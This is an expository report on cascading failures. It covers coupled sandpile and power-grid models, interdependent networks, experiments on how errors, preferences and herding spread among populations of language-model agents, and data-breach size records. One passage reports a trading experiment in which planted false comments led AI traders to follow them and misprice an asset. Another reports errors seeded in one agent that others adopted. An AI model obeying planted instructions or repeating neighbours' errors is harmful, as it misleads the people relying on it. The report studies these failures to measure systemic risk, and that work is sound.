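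Cascades of up to about 50 topplings became steadily more frequent with more linking, so owners who judge by these everyday incidents would choose isolation, which makes their networks' largest failures more likely. Networks with different capacities also do best at different levels of linking. When one had three neighbours per node and the other four, the smaller-capacity network did best at p of about 0.05 and the larger at about 0.3. Cascades that cross from the larger-capacity network into the smaller are on average 1.25 times the size of those that go the other way. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could start an arms race for capacity.

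They also ran the model on two real power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. In simulations with no links, the real eight, and sixteen, the largest cascades in the 504-node grid shrank as the number of links rose. If the optimum from the artificial networks carried over, the best number for these grids would be about 35, so adding links would help. Unequal loading can reverse this. With sixteen links, and with nodes in the smaller grid fifteen times as likely to receive new load as those in the larger, the largest cascades arriving from the smaller grid were as big as the larger grid's own. The actual load ratio for this pair was about 0.7, but some neighbouring grids in the region had ratios above 15.

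The sandpile model does not follow the laws of electricity, and the artificial networks were wired very regularly. Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulations in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks*, using two networks of 5,000 nodes that contained hubs. Where nodes with similar numbers of neighbours clustered together, linking random nodes reproduced the earlier rise in large cascades at high p. When hubs were linked to hubs instead, the chance of a large cascade in one network stayed roughly constant once p passed 0.2. The optimum for a single network therefore depends on the wiring, but under every wiring pattern, more links made cascades that spanned both networks more likely.

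Short loops also make the tail heavier. In networks of 10,000 nodes, Fiagbe and colleagues varied the number of triangles, in which two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. The tail exponent fell from about 1.64 with few triangles to about 1.36 with many. With few triangles, the chance that a cascade exceeds a given size drops by a factor of 4.4 for each tenfold increase in that size, compared with 2.3 with many. Firms that share suppliers with their own customers form triangles, which the branching formulas leave out.

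### How large a grid should be

In the sandpile, a failed node returns to service unchanged. After a blackout, engineers do more than restore the grid, and *Does size matter?* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2014) uses a power-grid model that includes their response. The model is called OPA, after the institutions that developed it.

Each simulated day, demand grows by 0.005 percent on average, or about 1.8 percent a year, with random fluctuations. Lines fail at random with a small probability. The model then redistributes the power among the remaining lines, and any line that becomes overloaded fails with probability p₁. This repeats until no more lines fail. Afterwards, the lines involved in the blackout get a 7 percent higher limit, which growing demand uses up in just under four years. Generators grow when spare capacity drops below a set margin. Growth in demand pushes the grid towards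 its limits and upgrades push it back, much as adding and losing sand do in the sandpile.

Carreras and colleagues built artificial grids of 100 to 1,600 nodes and compared each with a set of separate 100-node grids of the same total size. The single large grid had fewer blackouts because it had more sources of power and more routes for it when demand fluctuated. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both arrangements. But the chance of a large blackout fell exponentially with size in sixteen separate grids, while it followed a power law in a single grid of 1,600 nodes. The power law was already starting to appear at 800 nodes.

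To compare the two, Carreras and colleagues defined the cost of a blackout as the power lost multiplied by the duration. They assumed that duration grows in proportion to the power lost, so the cost grows with the square of the power lost. One blackout that loses 1,600 units then costs sixteen times as much as sixteen blackouts that lose 100 each. The optimal size is the one at which a single grid has the lowest risk relative to separate grids with the same number of nodes.

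| Chance that an overloaded line fails (p₁) | Optimal size in nodes |
|---|---|
| 0.075 | 230 |
| 0.037 | 332 |
| 0.028 | 449 |
| 0.018 | 656 |
| 0.009 | 1,895 |

More reliable lines allow a larger grid, and the optimal size is roughly proportional to 1/p₁. The last figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve because it lies beyond the largest simulated grid. A grid somewhat larger than the optimum can still be better than separate grids. Separate grids became cheaper only at about 1,000 nodes when p₁ = 0.037, and at about 500 when p₁ = 0.075.

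The result depends heavily on squaring the load lost. If cost were proportional to the load lost, the single grid would be better at every size, since it had fewer blackouts of about the same average size. Whether integration is worth its risk therefore depends partly on how much worse one failure of a whole economy is than many failures of its parts. Carreras and colleagues address that question only for blackouts, and they use an assumption about duration in place of missing data. They expect that coupling a grid to other infrastructure would lower the optimal size, because earlier work found that coupling enlarges the largest events disproportionately. They also suggest that weak links between tightly connected regions might keep most of the benefit of size.

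### Networks that cannot work alone

Links in the coupled sandpiles and the OPA grids move load. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) studies links that make nodes in two networks depend on each other. Its example is a power network and the communication network that controls it. Each power station is paired with one computer, and if either fails, the other does too. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network.

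The simulation removes a random fraction of nodes from one network. Their partners in the other network fail immediately. Some surviving nodes are cut off from the main cluster, so they fail, and then their partners fail. This breaks up the other network further, and the damage passes back and forth until either a stable core remains or every node has failed.

A single random network in which each node has *a* neighbours on average keeps a main cluster as long as the surviving fraction of nodes, *p*, is above 1/*a*. An interdependent pair of such networks needs *p* to be above 2.4554/*a*. With four neighbours on average, a single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes before it falls apart, and the pair can lose only 39 percent. With 2.5 neighbours, the figures are 60 percent and less than 2 percent.

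The collapse is also abrupt, whereas a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage increases. In the pair with four neighbours, 31 percent of the nodes still work just before the threshold, and none do just past it. The same initial damage would leave about 54 percent of a single network's nodes in a working cluster. Hubs make a single network robust to random failures, but they make the pair more fragile because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

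These results are exact only for infinitely large networks. In finite networks, chance decides the outcome near the threshold, and some simulated pairs of 128,000 nodes survived damage that destroyed others. The range of damage over which both outcomes are possible shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of nodes, so it is a tenth as wide for a pair a hundred times as large. At the threshold, the number of stages grows as N^(1/4), so a pair sixteen times as large takes about twice as many stages to fall apart. A larger pair therefore gives operators a little more warning, but its size does not limit the damage. The largest failure is the whole system, so it grows in proportion to N, compared with N^(2/3) for a cascade at the critical point in which each component fails once.

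The distance between partners also affects how the networks collapse. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) reviews simulations of two square grids in which each node's partner lies within a certain range. When partners are only a few steps away, damage stays local and the networks decline gradually. At longer ranges the collapse is abrupt. When partners can be anywhere, each failure causes about one more for a long time, and the network shrinks so slowly that it can look stable partway through its collapse.

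Gross and colleagues also describe a regime in which the system withstands scattered random failures but not a concentrated one. A local hole larger than a critical radius spreads until the whole system fails. This radius does not depend on the system's size, so the same local damage destroys a small pair of networks or an enormous one. In this regime, linking more components does increase the size of the largest failure, without increasing the damage needed to start it.

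Gross and colleagues describe the same effect in a laboratory experiment, where two superconducting layers were separated by a material that conducts heat but not electricity. Measured alone, each layer lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed. When the layers were coupled, heat from failing spots in one weakened the other, and both lost superconductivity abruptly at the same temperature. The experiment tested only long-range coupling, and the regime in which a local hole destroys the whole system has not yet been tested physically.

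### Why the results differ

One reason is that the simulations measure different things. Brummitt and colleagues count how often a single added grain sets off a large cascade, while Buldyrev and colleagues ask how much initial damage destroys both networks. But the effect of the links also differs between simulations that use the same test.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, found that the effect of linking two networks depends on how the model represents failures. They paired a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes with a communication network of similar layout, connected a varying fraction of the nodes, and knocked out 5 percent at random. Under Buldyrev's rules, more connections made the system more fragile. They then used a model of actual power flows, in which the communication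 network reports overloads to a control centre and the centre cuts supply or demand to relieve them. In this model, more connections made the grid more robust.

It remained so even in a version where communication nodes could lose power, each failing with a probability of one half if its grid node had shed half its load. The advantage disappeared only in a third version, in which generators and customers stopped as soon as their communication node did. In all these cases the best arrangement was either no connection or full connection, with no optimum in between like the one in the coupled sandpiles. The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* reports the same split for smart grids, where coupling increases robustness if a power station keeps running when its control unit fails, and reduces it if the station stops.

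Whether a link helps depends largely on what happens at one end when the other fails. The results also depend on assumptions about recovery, which differ widely between simulations.

| Simulation | What a link does | After a failure | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brummitt and colleagues | Carries excess load | Node works again at once | Fewer large cascades in each network, up to a point; larger joint ones |
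| Carreras and colleagues | Carries power from farther away | Lines return with higher limits | Fewer blackouts, heavier tail |
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Makes two nodes need each other | Node stays down | Total collapse after less damage |
| Korkali and colleagues, grid nodes run without their partner | Carries measurements and commands | Node stays down, but the control centre can cut load | Less damage |
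| Korkali and colleagues, grid nodes stop with their partner | Carries commands and makes grid nodes need them | Same | More damage |

In the sandpile model, a network works again right after a cascade topples every node, and it carries less load than before. In Buldyrev's model, failed nodes never recover. Real systems fall between these, and the faster they are repaired, the closer they are to the sandpile. If operators can restart a failed service before the systems that depend on it run out of battery or stored data, the failure doesn't spread to them. None of these simulations includes repair during a cascade, so none can estimate how fast repair would have to be to stop one.

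### Which kind of link connects AI systems

A link shares load if it lets a firm send its requests to a second AI provider when the first is busy. A link creates dependence if a payment agent cannot act until another firm's agent approves, unless a person or an older program can take over. A contract or a network diagram may not show which kind a link is, but disconnecting one system on purpose shows whether the other continues, how well, and for how long. Outage logs give weaker evidence. If one service fails and the traffic at another rises, load is moving between them. If the other's error rate rises while its traffic does not, it probably depends on the service that failed.

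Load sharing helps only while the neighbouring network has spare capacity. In the coupled sandpiles, grains land at random, so the two networks are seldom full at the same time. But a market panic or a cyberattack could load every AI provider at once, and a thousand firms with the same backup provider would all turn to it in the same hour, when it had no capacity to spare.

A link can also change from one kind to the other while the connection stays the same. When a hospital first uses an AI system to schedule operations, its staff can still do the job by hand. If it later dismisses the schedulers, it depends on the system, and the simulations in which links create dependence describe the connection better. Distance also doesn't limit software dependencies, so they resemble Gross and colleagues' long-range case more than the local one. Backups that work without the linked system serve the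 same purpose as the batteries in Korkali's grid.

None of this covers links that carry information. Grains of sand are conserved, so a node with three neighbours must collect three grains before it can send one to each. An AI agent can send the same wrong result to a thousand others without any build-up. Models of spreading activation are closer to this case, and *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) describes some in which coupled layers produce global cascades that neither layer would produce alone. But these models assume the rules for when one node activates another. Only experiments with agents can measure how readily an agent accepts and repeats a neighbour's mistake.

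## Experiments with populations of AI agents

In 2026, researchers tested how easily false claims, preferences and choices spread through groups of three to 1,000 language-model agents. Others measured how often models that don't exchange messages make the same mistake.

### Passing on a false claim

The simplest experiment introduces one error and counts the agents that adopt it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) puts the error in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. When agents work in a chain, the share that has adopted the error rises in steps, one agent at a time. An agent with several neighbours may receive the error more than once, and each message is another chance to adopt it. If each message independently has a 30 percent chance of leading the agent to adopt the error, an agent that receives three messages has a 66 percent chance of adopting it.

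*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) varied the number of links among six copies of xAI's Grok 4.3, from a ring in which each agent had two neighbours to a network in which every agent was linked to every other. The agents answered invented questions with two possible answers, and each had a private source with a stated reliability of 74 to 90 percent. The researchers gave one agent the wrong answer and told its neighbours that its report was 80 percent reliable.

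| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopt the false answer at once | Final share of the other five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The middle column averages 36 questions, and the last column averages the 12 of them that the researchers followed until spreading stopped. In every network a third of the neighbours that received the false answer adopted it, so more links meant more adopters. The design made this almost inevitable, because two of the six private sources were less than 80 percent reliable and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. Only agents with either of those sources could adopt the false answer, and four links per agent were already enough to reach them. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction following, and it does not measure how often agents accept errors in ordinary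 work.

Their theory of safe connectivity is more useful. Agents need enough neighbours to catch their own mistakes by comparing answers, but few enough that an error doesn't multiply. If k is the number of neighbours, τ the exposure to an error that each link carries, and q the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error, the branching ratio is qτk. The safe range is therefore

k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

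where k* is the smallest number of neighbours that makes a majority vote accurate enough. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time and need to reach 90 percent accuracy together, which takes 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, the upper limit is 25 neighbours, so a safe range exists. With q = 2/3 the limit falls to 12.5, and no regular network of this kind is both accurate and safe. In simulations with q = 1/3, the chance that an error spread to at least seven agents rose from 5 percent with 16 neighbours to 20 percent with 30.

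The upper limit is based on the assumption that every new link adds exposure. If an agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, each link weakens as it gains neighbours, and the branching ratio stays the same however dense the network is. A software agent can send the same message to ten more agents with almost no extra effort, so the first assumption is probably closer to practice. The lower limit is based on the assumption that agents make mistakes independently, but measurements show that they share errors.

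Preferences can pass between agents too, although the evidence is weak. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three copies of DeepSeek's chat model judge one another's answers, and moved each agent towards the answering strategies that its judge preferred. One agent's preferences shifted another's by 14 to 30 percent on Liu's measure. The effect shrank to about 1 percent along a chain of three links. Liu reports that the same preferences cascade when all three agents are connected, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influences, 1.39, is above 1.

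That matrix counts each agent's influence on itself as 1, so any influence between agents pushes the eigenvalue above 1. Without those entries the eigenvalue is 0.39, which in an epidemic model would mean that the preference dies out. Liu also replaced the judges with coin flips. The average shift was 0.13 with coin flips and 0.20 with real judges, but with only six pairs of agents the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). A committee of three judges cut the shift by 69 percent. The three had nearly identical preferences, so Liu attributes the reduction to averaging and not to diversity.

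### Gradual growth and sudden jumps

In a larger experiment, whether a cascade grew smoothly or suddenly depended on how the agents were connected. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) built networks of 1,000 agents, all running a small open-weight model from Mistral. A random fraction of the agents started by sharing a political post. The others learned how many of the accounts they followed had shared it and decided whether to do the same. An agent that declined could decide again when more of those accounts shared the post.

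In a sparse random network with two links per agent on average, the final number of sharers grew gradually with the number of starters for three of the four posts. In a random network with five links per agent, and in one with hubs, the cascade stayed small until starters made up a certain share of the population, then jumped to more than half of the agents. This tipping point was between 6 and 21 percent, depending on the post and the network.

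Sharing of the fourth post, on gun rights, jumped even in the sparse network, where 1.6 percent of agents were enough to get 73 percent to share it. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82 percent of the time after only one of them had, compared with at most 23 percent for the other posts. When one contact's sharing is often enough to make an agent share, a cascade can grow from very few starters, which is the branching-process condition of a ratio of at least 1.

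Agents with more contacts share a post after a smaller fraction, but a larger number, of those contacts have shared it. An agent almost never shared a post after 2 of its 10 contacts had, but did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time after 20 of 100 had. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once roughly 30 percent of them (about 6) had, and agents with 152 contacts once roughly 10 percent (about 15) had.

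Baumann and Starnini measured these responses by querying one agent at a time, and the measurements closely predicted the cascades in the full networks. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were badly wrong. An operator could in principle use the method to find a tipping point before deploying agents. However, the method required about two million queries per post, and the agents had no memory and saw only a count.

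The theory behind the predictions uses the share of agents that start a cascade, but not the size of the network. If it holds at larger scales, a network of a million agents would need about 60,000 starters to tip, compared with 60 in a network of 1,000. Independent mistakes would seldom produce so many at once, but a fault in a model that all the agents run could. The cascade would then reach more than half of the network, so in such cases the largest event would grow in proportion to the number of agents. The evidence comes from one small model, one prompt that told the agents to maximize engagement, and four posts. Sharing a post is also easier than acting on a false instruction, so the specific tipping points are a poor guide to other tasks.

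### Cascade size and the number of agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) measured the full distribution of cascade sizes. They ran groups of 8 to 512 agents, doubling the number each time, on about 400 tasks from standard tests of coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. They connected the agents in seven different ways, for a total of about 98,000 runs and 1.5 million recorded interactions. Every agent in the main experiments ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. An agent could hand a subtask to another, revise a claim, contradict it, or merge several claims into one. A cascade is all the events that descend from one original claim, and its size is the number of those events.

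A power law with an exponential cutoff fitted the cascade sizes better than a pure power law or a log-normal distribution. For all cascades combined, the exponent was 2.22 and the cutoff was 57 events. Denser networks generally had higher cutoffs.

| Connections | Tail exponent | Cutoff (events) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2.49 | 23 |
| Hierarchy | 2.16 | 35 |
| Star | 2.21 | 44 |
| Everyone to everyone | 2.15 | 61 |

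The cutoff also rose with the depth of the task, from 25 events for question answering to 54 for planning. Stronger models sustained longer cascades, with a cutoff of 9 for the smallest model tested and 57 for GPT-4o mini. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the heavy tail to agents' tendency to respond to claims that already have many responses. They suggest that the agents operate near the critical point, but a critical branching process would give an exponent of 1.5, well below the 2.22 they measured.

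The average size of the largest cascade grew as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so 64 times as many agents produced a largest cascade about 34 times as big. Venkatesh and Cui compare this power with a predicted 0.82, which is 1/(α − 1), where α is their exponent for the distribution of cascade sizes. They conclude that the growth follows directly from the distribution's heavy tail.

They use Newman's rule for the largest of n draws from a power law, where n is the number of cascades. The rule applies to the number of agents only if groups with 64 times as many agents produce 64 times as many cascades. Their cascade counts are too low for that. If the smallest groups had one cascade per run and the number grew in proportion to the agents, the average over all group sizes would be about 18 per run, but they report an average between two and four, depending on the table. The rule also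 assumes a power law without a cutoff, which their own fits reject. It is therefore probably a coincidence that 0.85 is close to 0.82.

If extra sampling cannot explain the growth, the cascades themselves must have become longer in larger groups. Fitting the cutoff separately for each group size would test this directly, but Venkatesh and Cui fit it by type of network, task and model, not by number of agents. Their pooled fit has an exponent of 2.22 and a cutoff of 57. With those values, the largest of the 123,400 cascades in the fitted range should have had about 330 events, and the chance of one with 1,320 is less than one in 100 million. Their largest cascade had 1,320. Some of the runs must therefore have had a much higher cutoff, perhaps around 300, unless the exponential form is wrong for the largest cascades. No single type of network or task in their tables has a cutoff above 61,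 so the number of agents is the most likely explanation.

Longer cascades in larger groups would not show that the additional agents were the cause, because Venkatesh and Cui also gave larger groups more work. Their rule usually creates 5 tasks for 8 agents and 105 for 512, with dependencies between the tasks. Each run lasted 20 steps, so if every agent can act at each step, 8 agents can take up to 160 actions and 512 can take up to 10,240. The extra tasks or the extra actions could lengthen cascades even if agents responded to one another exactly as before. Adding agents to a fixed workload would separate these effects.

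A higher cutoff also matters less economically here than in the earlier examples, because the exponent is above 2. Raising the cutoff from 57 to 300 increases the average size of cascades with at least 8 events from 17 to only 23.

These cascades are also chains of work, so a long one may come from agents solving a difficult problem. But cascade size and failure are related. Task success held up at moderate activity and then fell, and 68 percent of the most active runs failed. Failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than successful runs. Large cascades in large groups had far more delegations, revisions and contradictions per merge than small cascades in small groups.

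Venkatesh and Cui then added a rule that made agents merge their claims whenever merging fell too far behind. With the rule, the cutoff came at a smaller cascade size, and task success rose by 2 to 12 percent, with the largest gains in densely connected planning tasks. The size of the largest cascades therefore depends partly on a rule that the operator can change.

### Following the crowd

Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages, for example when they see what earlier agents chose. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), using a design from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Some of the markets showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Songs that were popular early tended to stay popular, and the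 most popular songs differed from market to market.

The new version used 48 computer-generated songs, 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each model's agents filled 17 separate worlds. In one of these, 1,440 agents decided without seeing anyone else's choices, which gave a measure of each song's appeal to that model. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who acted in turn and saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order and eight by popularity. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend.

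Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the recommendations in each world diverged from the independent choices. When agents saw the counts with the songs in random order, they diverged on average about nine times as much as people did. When the songs were also ranked by popularity, the ratio was about four, partly because people also diverge more with a ranked list. In the ranked worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

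The human markets also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16, popularity was closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, popularity sometimes moved closer to the independent ranking and sometimes further away, and in the ranked worlds the average change was close to zero. An early accident could therefore persist in a population of agents where a human crowd would gradually undo it, although the agents might also correct it over a longer run.

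More capable models herded less. In the ranked worlds, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models that were less susceptible to herding did not always correct themselves. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of 4 reduced herding in every condition but didn't eliminate it, so part of the effect comes from how few songs each agent examined for itself.

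The comparison with people is loose because participants in 2006 listened to songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while the agents read lyrics and always chose four. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed before anyone can attribute the difference to the models. All the influence worlds had the same number of agents, so the results cannot show whether herding gets worse as populations grow.

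### Making the same mistake

Models can fail together even without access to each other's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

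Even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline, which estimates how often two models should agree on a wrong answer from how often other models do so on the same question. This baseline helps explain why models agree, but an organization that relies on several models has to deal with their shared errors whatever the cause.

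*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but a majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation between their errors of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters found values of about 0.1 to 0.3, though on other questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures copies of the same model and gives an error correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

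N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For ten agents this is 1.4, and for any number of them it stays below 1.5. In that experiment, a market of ten agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent on its own.

Correlations this large undermine the lower limit of Niu and colleagues' safe range. In their example, an agent reaches 90 percent accuracy by combining its own answer with those of 16 neighbours. If the errors were as correlated as in the forecasting market, those 17 answers would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. No number of links would then reach the target, so the safe range would disappear. Correlated errors also weaken checks between agents. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

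Using several suppliers also protects less than it appears to. In the earlier example of a shared fault, spreading agents over five models cut the largest likely loss to a fifth, but only because the models' faults were independent. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere, but the result shows how similar the decisions of nominally separate firms can be.

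These tests mostly measure whether models give similar answers to exam questions, not whether they fail at the same time in operation. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, came closer by studying trades. They gave seven models 64 market situations and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining trading was correlated between models, and more so for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half that of a single model. This measured floor corresponds to the one that Nagaraj and Lee derived for agents that share a fault.

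Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset, with copies of a single model trading alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose. The effect reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The pricing error then grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times its baseline when they made up the whole market. Every trade moved the price in the right direction with neutral comments, but only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades did with the false ones. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow a planted instruction.

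More capable models copied one another less in the song experiment but made more similar mistakes in the exam and trading data. If both trends continue, better models would lower the branching ratio of an error that starts in one agent but raise the number of agents that fail at once from a common cause. Operators who monitor only spreading errors would see an improvement even as the risk of simultaneous failures grew.

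### What laboratory populations leave out

These populations include no people, and the human data in the song comparison come from an experiment done two decades earlier. In a company, an employee might question a strange instruction, call the sender or switch the agent off. They might equally approve the instruction without reading it, or pass it to a colleague whose systems the agents cannot reach. Experiments with agents alone cannot show which of these responses is more common.

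No one loses money in these experiments, and an agent that shares a post or recommends a bad song keeps its place in the network. Firms would probably restrict agents that caused losses, which would make later cascades smaller. In financial markets, losses can also force sales that cause further losses, but the simulated market had only one asset and no lending, so losses could not spread to other markets.

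Most of these experiments use copies of one model. Agents in the real economy differ in their models, instructions and private data, and an agent with different information may reject a claim that its neighbours accept. Models from different companies make correlated errors, which suggests that the mixture is less varied than the number of suppliers implies. However, the experiments seldom measure how an error spreads through a mixed population.

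The populations are also small. For 1,000 agents that can each fail once, the critical window described earlier covers branching ratios from about 0.9 to 1.1, so an experiment of this size can hardly distinguish a safely subcritical population from a critical one. With a million agents, the two would behave very differently.

The main limitation of these experiments is that the agents in each one work in a single setting. None of the agents controls a power station or a payment system on which others depend. Nor does any experiment join two separately run populations and vary the links between them, as Brummitt and colleagues did with sandpile models. Researchers could do this with existing tools by giving two groups of agents different kinds of fixed workloads, planting errors in one group, adding links between the groups step by step, and fitting the cutoff for harmful cascades at each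 step.

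## Size records of blackouts, data breaches and cyber losses

Failure records from older networks are a rough substitute for that experiment. Company databases, the internet and power grids have all grown and become more connected over decades. If larger and more connected systems have larger worst cases, their biggest recorded failures should have grown too. The largest data breaches did grow, although the biggest known theft dates from 2013. Losses from the costliest cyberattacks fell after 2004. The blackout records are too short to show a trend, but the Iberian blackout of April 2025 shows how links between grids behaved during a total collapse.

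### Data breaches

Researchers disagree about whether data breaches are getting bigger. Wheatley and colleagues reported in 2016 that the largest ones were growing. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no growth in size. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, found growth only in thefts by outside hackers. The three studies counted different breaches.

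| Study | Countries | Breaches counted | Period | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2016 | All | 619 with more than 50,000 records | January 2007 to April 2015 | Yes |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2016 | United States | 2,253 of any known size | January 2005 to September 2015 | No |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2019 | United States | 1,713 with more than 10,000 records | January 2005 to September 2017 | Hacks only |

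The first study, by Wheatley and his co-authors, looked for a maximum breach size using extreme value theory, which infers how a distribution ends from its largest observations. They fitted the standard curve to the logarithms of the 50 breaches above about 5 million records. The largest sizes dropped off more sharply than an unlimited power law would allow. The estimated maximum was about 200 million records in 2015, close to the largest breaches in the data, and they expected it to grow by half within five years. Between 2007 and 2015, α fell from 1.57 to 1.37, while the number of large breaches stayed at about 76 a year. They warned that a breach at a company like Facebook, which then held data on 1.4 billion users, could exceed the estimated maximum.

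The 2019 study includes a breach of 3 billion records at a large web company, ten times the maximum that the earlier forecast implied for 2020. Its size matches Yahoo's 2013 breach, which the company disclosed in full only in October 2017. The estimate of 200 million was therefore probably already too low when it appeared, because the data did not yet include the largest breach.

In 2019 Wheatley and colleagues put the maximum size of a breach in the tens of billions of records, based on their judgement of how much data organizations hold rather than an estimate from breach sizes. Their truncated power law stopped at the largest hack observed, their forecast assumed a maximum of 10 billion, and a log-normal curve with no maximum fitted the data equally well. The evidence that hacks are getting larger is firmer. Hacks of more than 10,000 records became 8 percent more frequent each year, and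 hacks of more than a million records 19 percent more frequent. The power-law exponent for hacks fell from between 1.6 and 1.7 before 2007 to between 1.3 and 1.4 after 2015. Lost devices, accidental disclosures and thefts by insiders showed no such trend.

Edwards and colleagues used the list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit, which was also the main source for the 2019 study. They compared models in which the typical breach size changed over time with a model in which it stayed constant. The constant model performed better for both malicious and negligent breaches, and also when they looked only at breaches of at least 500,000 records. They simulated breaches from the constant model, and the total number of records exposed rose by 282 percent from one year to the next in 17.6 percent of cases, so a large annual jump is weak evidence of a trend.

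That warning is sound, but the conclusion Edwards and his co-authors drew has not held up well. Their malicious category combined hacking with insider theft and card fraud, which would weaken a trend confined to hacks. Their data also ended before the largest breaches became public. They gave a breach of 80 million records or more a 25.7 percent chance of happening within three years. Their fitted curves give one of 3 billion a chance of about 1 in 900 per year, or roughly 1 percent per decade. They had noticed that their curve fitted poorly above a million records, the range that determines how large the worst breach can be.

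Newer headlines contain bigger numbers that are harder to compare. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn "colossal" breach exposes 24 billion records including personal info* on a single database that someone had filled with earlier leaks. The 2019 study does not count such collections as breaches. Counting this one would raise the record eightfold even though no organization had lost more data than before. In November, Gonzales (2026) described in *Two Database Leaks Expose More Than 3.5 Billion Records* two unrelated databases that their owners had left unsecured. At least one must have held more than 1.75 billion records. Somebody could have copied these exposed records, but they may not have been stolen.

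Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a more comparable figure. It lists 1,969 breaches in the first half of 2026 that affected at least 343 million people. One breach at Instructure, the company behind the Canvas learning platform, accounted for about 270 million of them, or nearly 80 percent. That is above the 2015 estimate of the maximum but less than a tenth of the 3 billion records in the largest known hack. None of these events clearly exceeds that hack as a theft from one organization, so the size of the largest breach jumped sharply once and may not have grown since.

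### Why breaches can grow without spreading

A breach of this kind is not a cascade, because the thief copies data that one organization holds. The largest possible breach is therefore the size of the largest store of data, and growth in that maximum reflects the concentration of data more than the connections between systems.

In 2016 Wheatley and colleagues measured how data breaches varied with market value among firms listed on US stock exchanges. The chance of a breach rose as market value to the power 0.6. The size of the largest breaches rose as market value to the power 0.66, up to a value of about $10 billion, and then levelled off. By these figures, a firm ten times as large suffers about 4 times as many breaches and, below the $10 billion level, its largest are about 4.6 times as big. If ten equal firms below that level merged and moved their data into one system, they would have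 about four breaches instead of ten, but the largest would be several times bigger.

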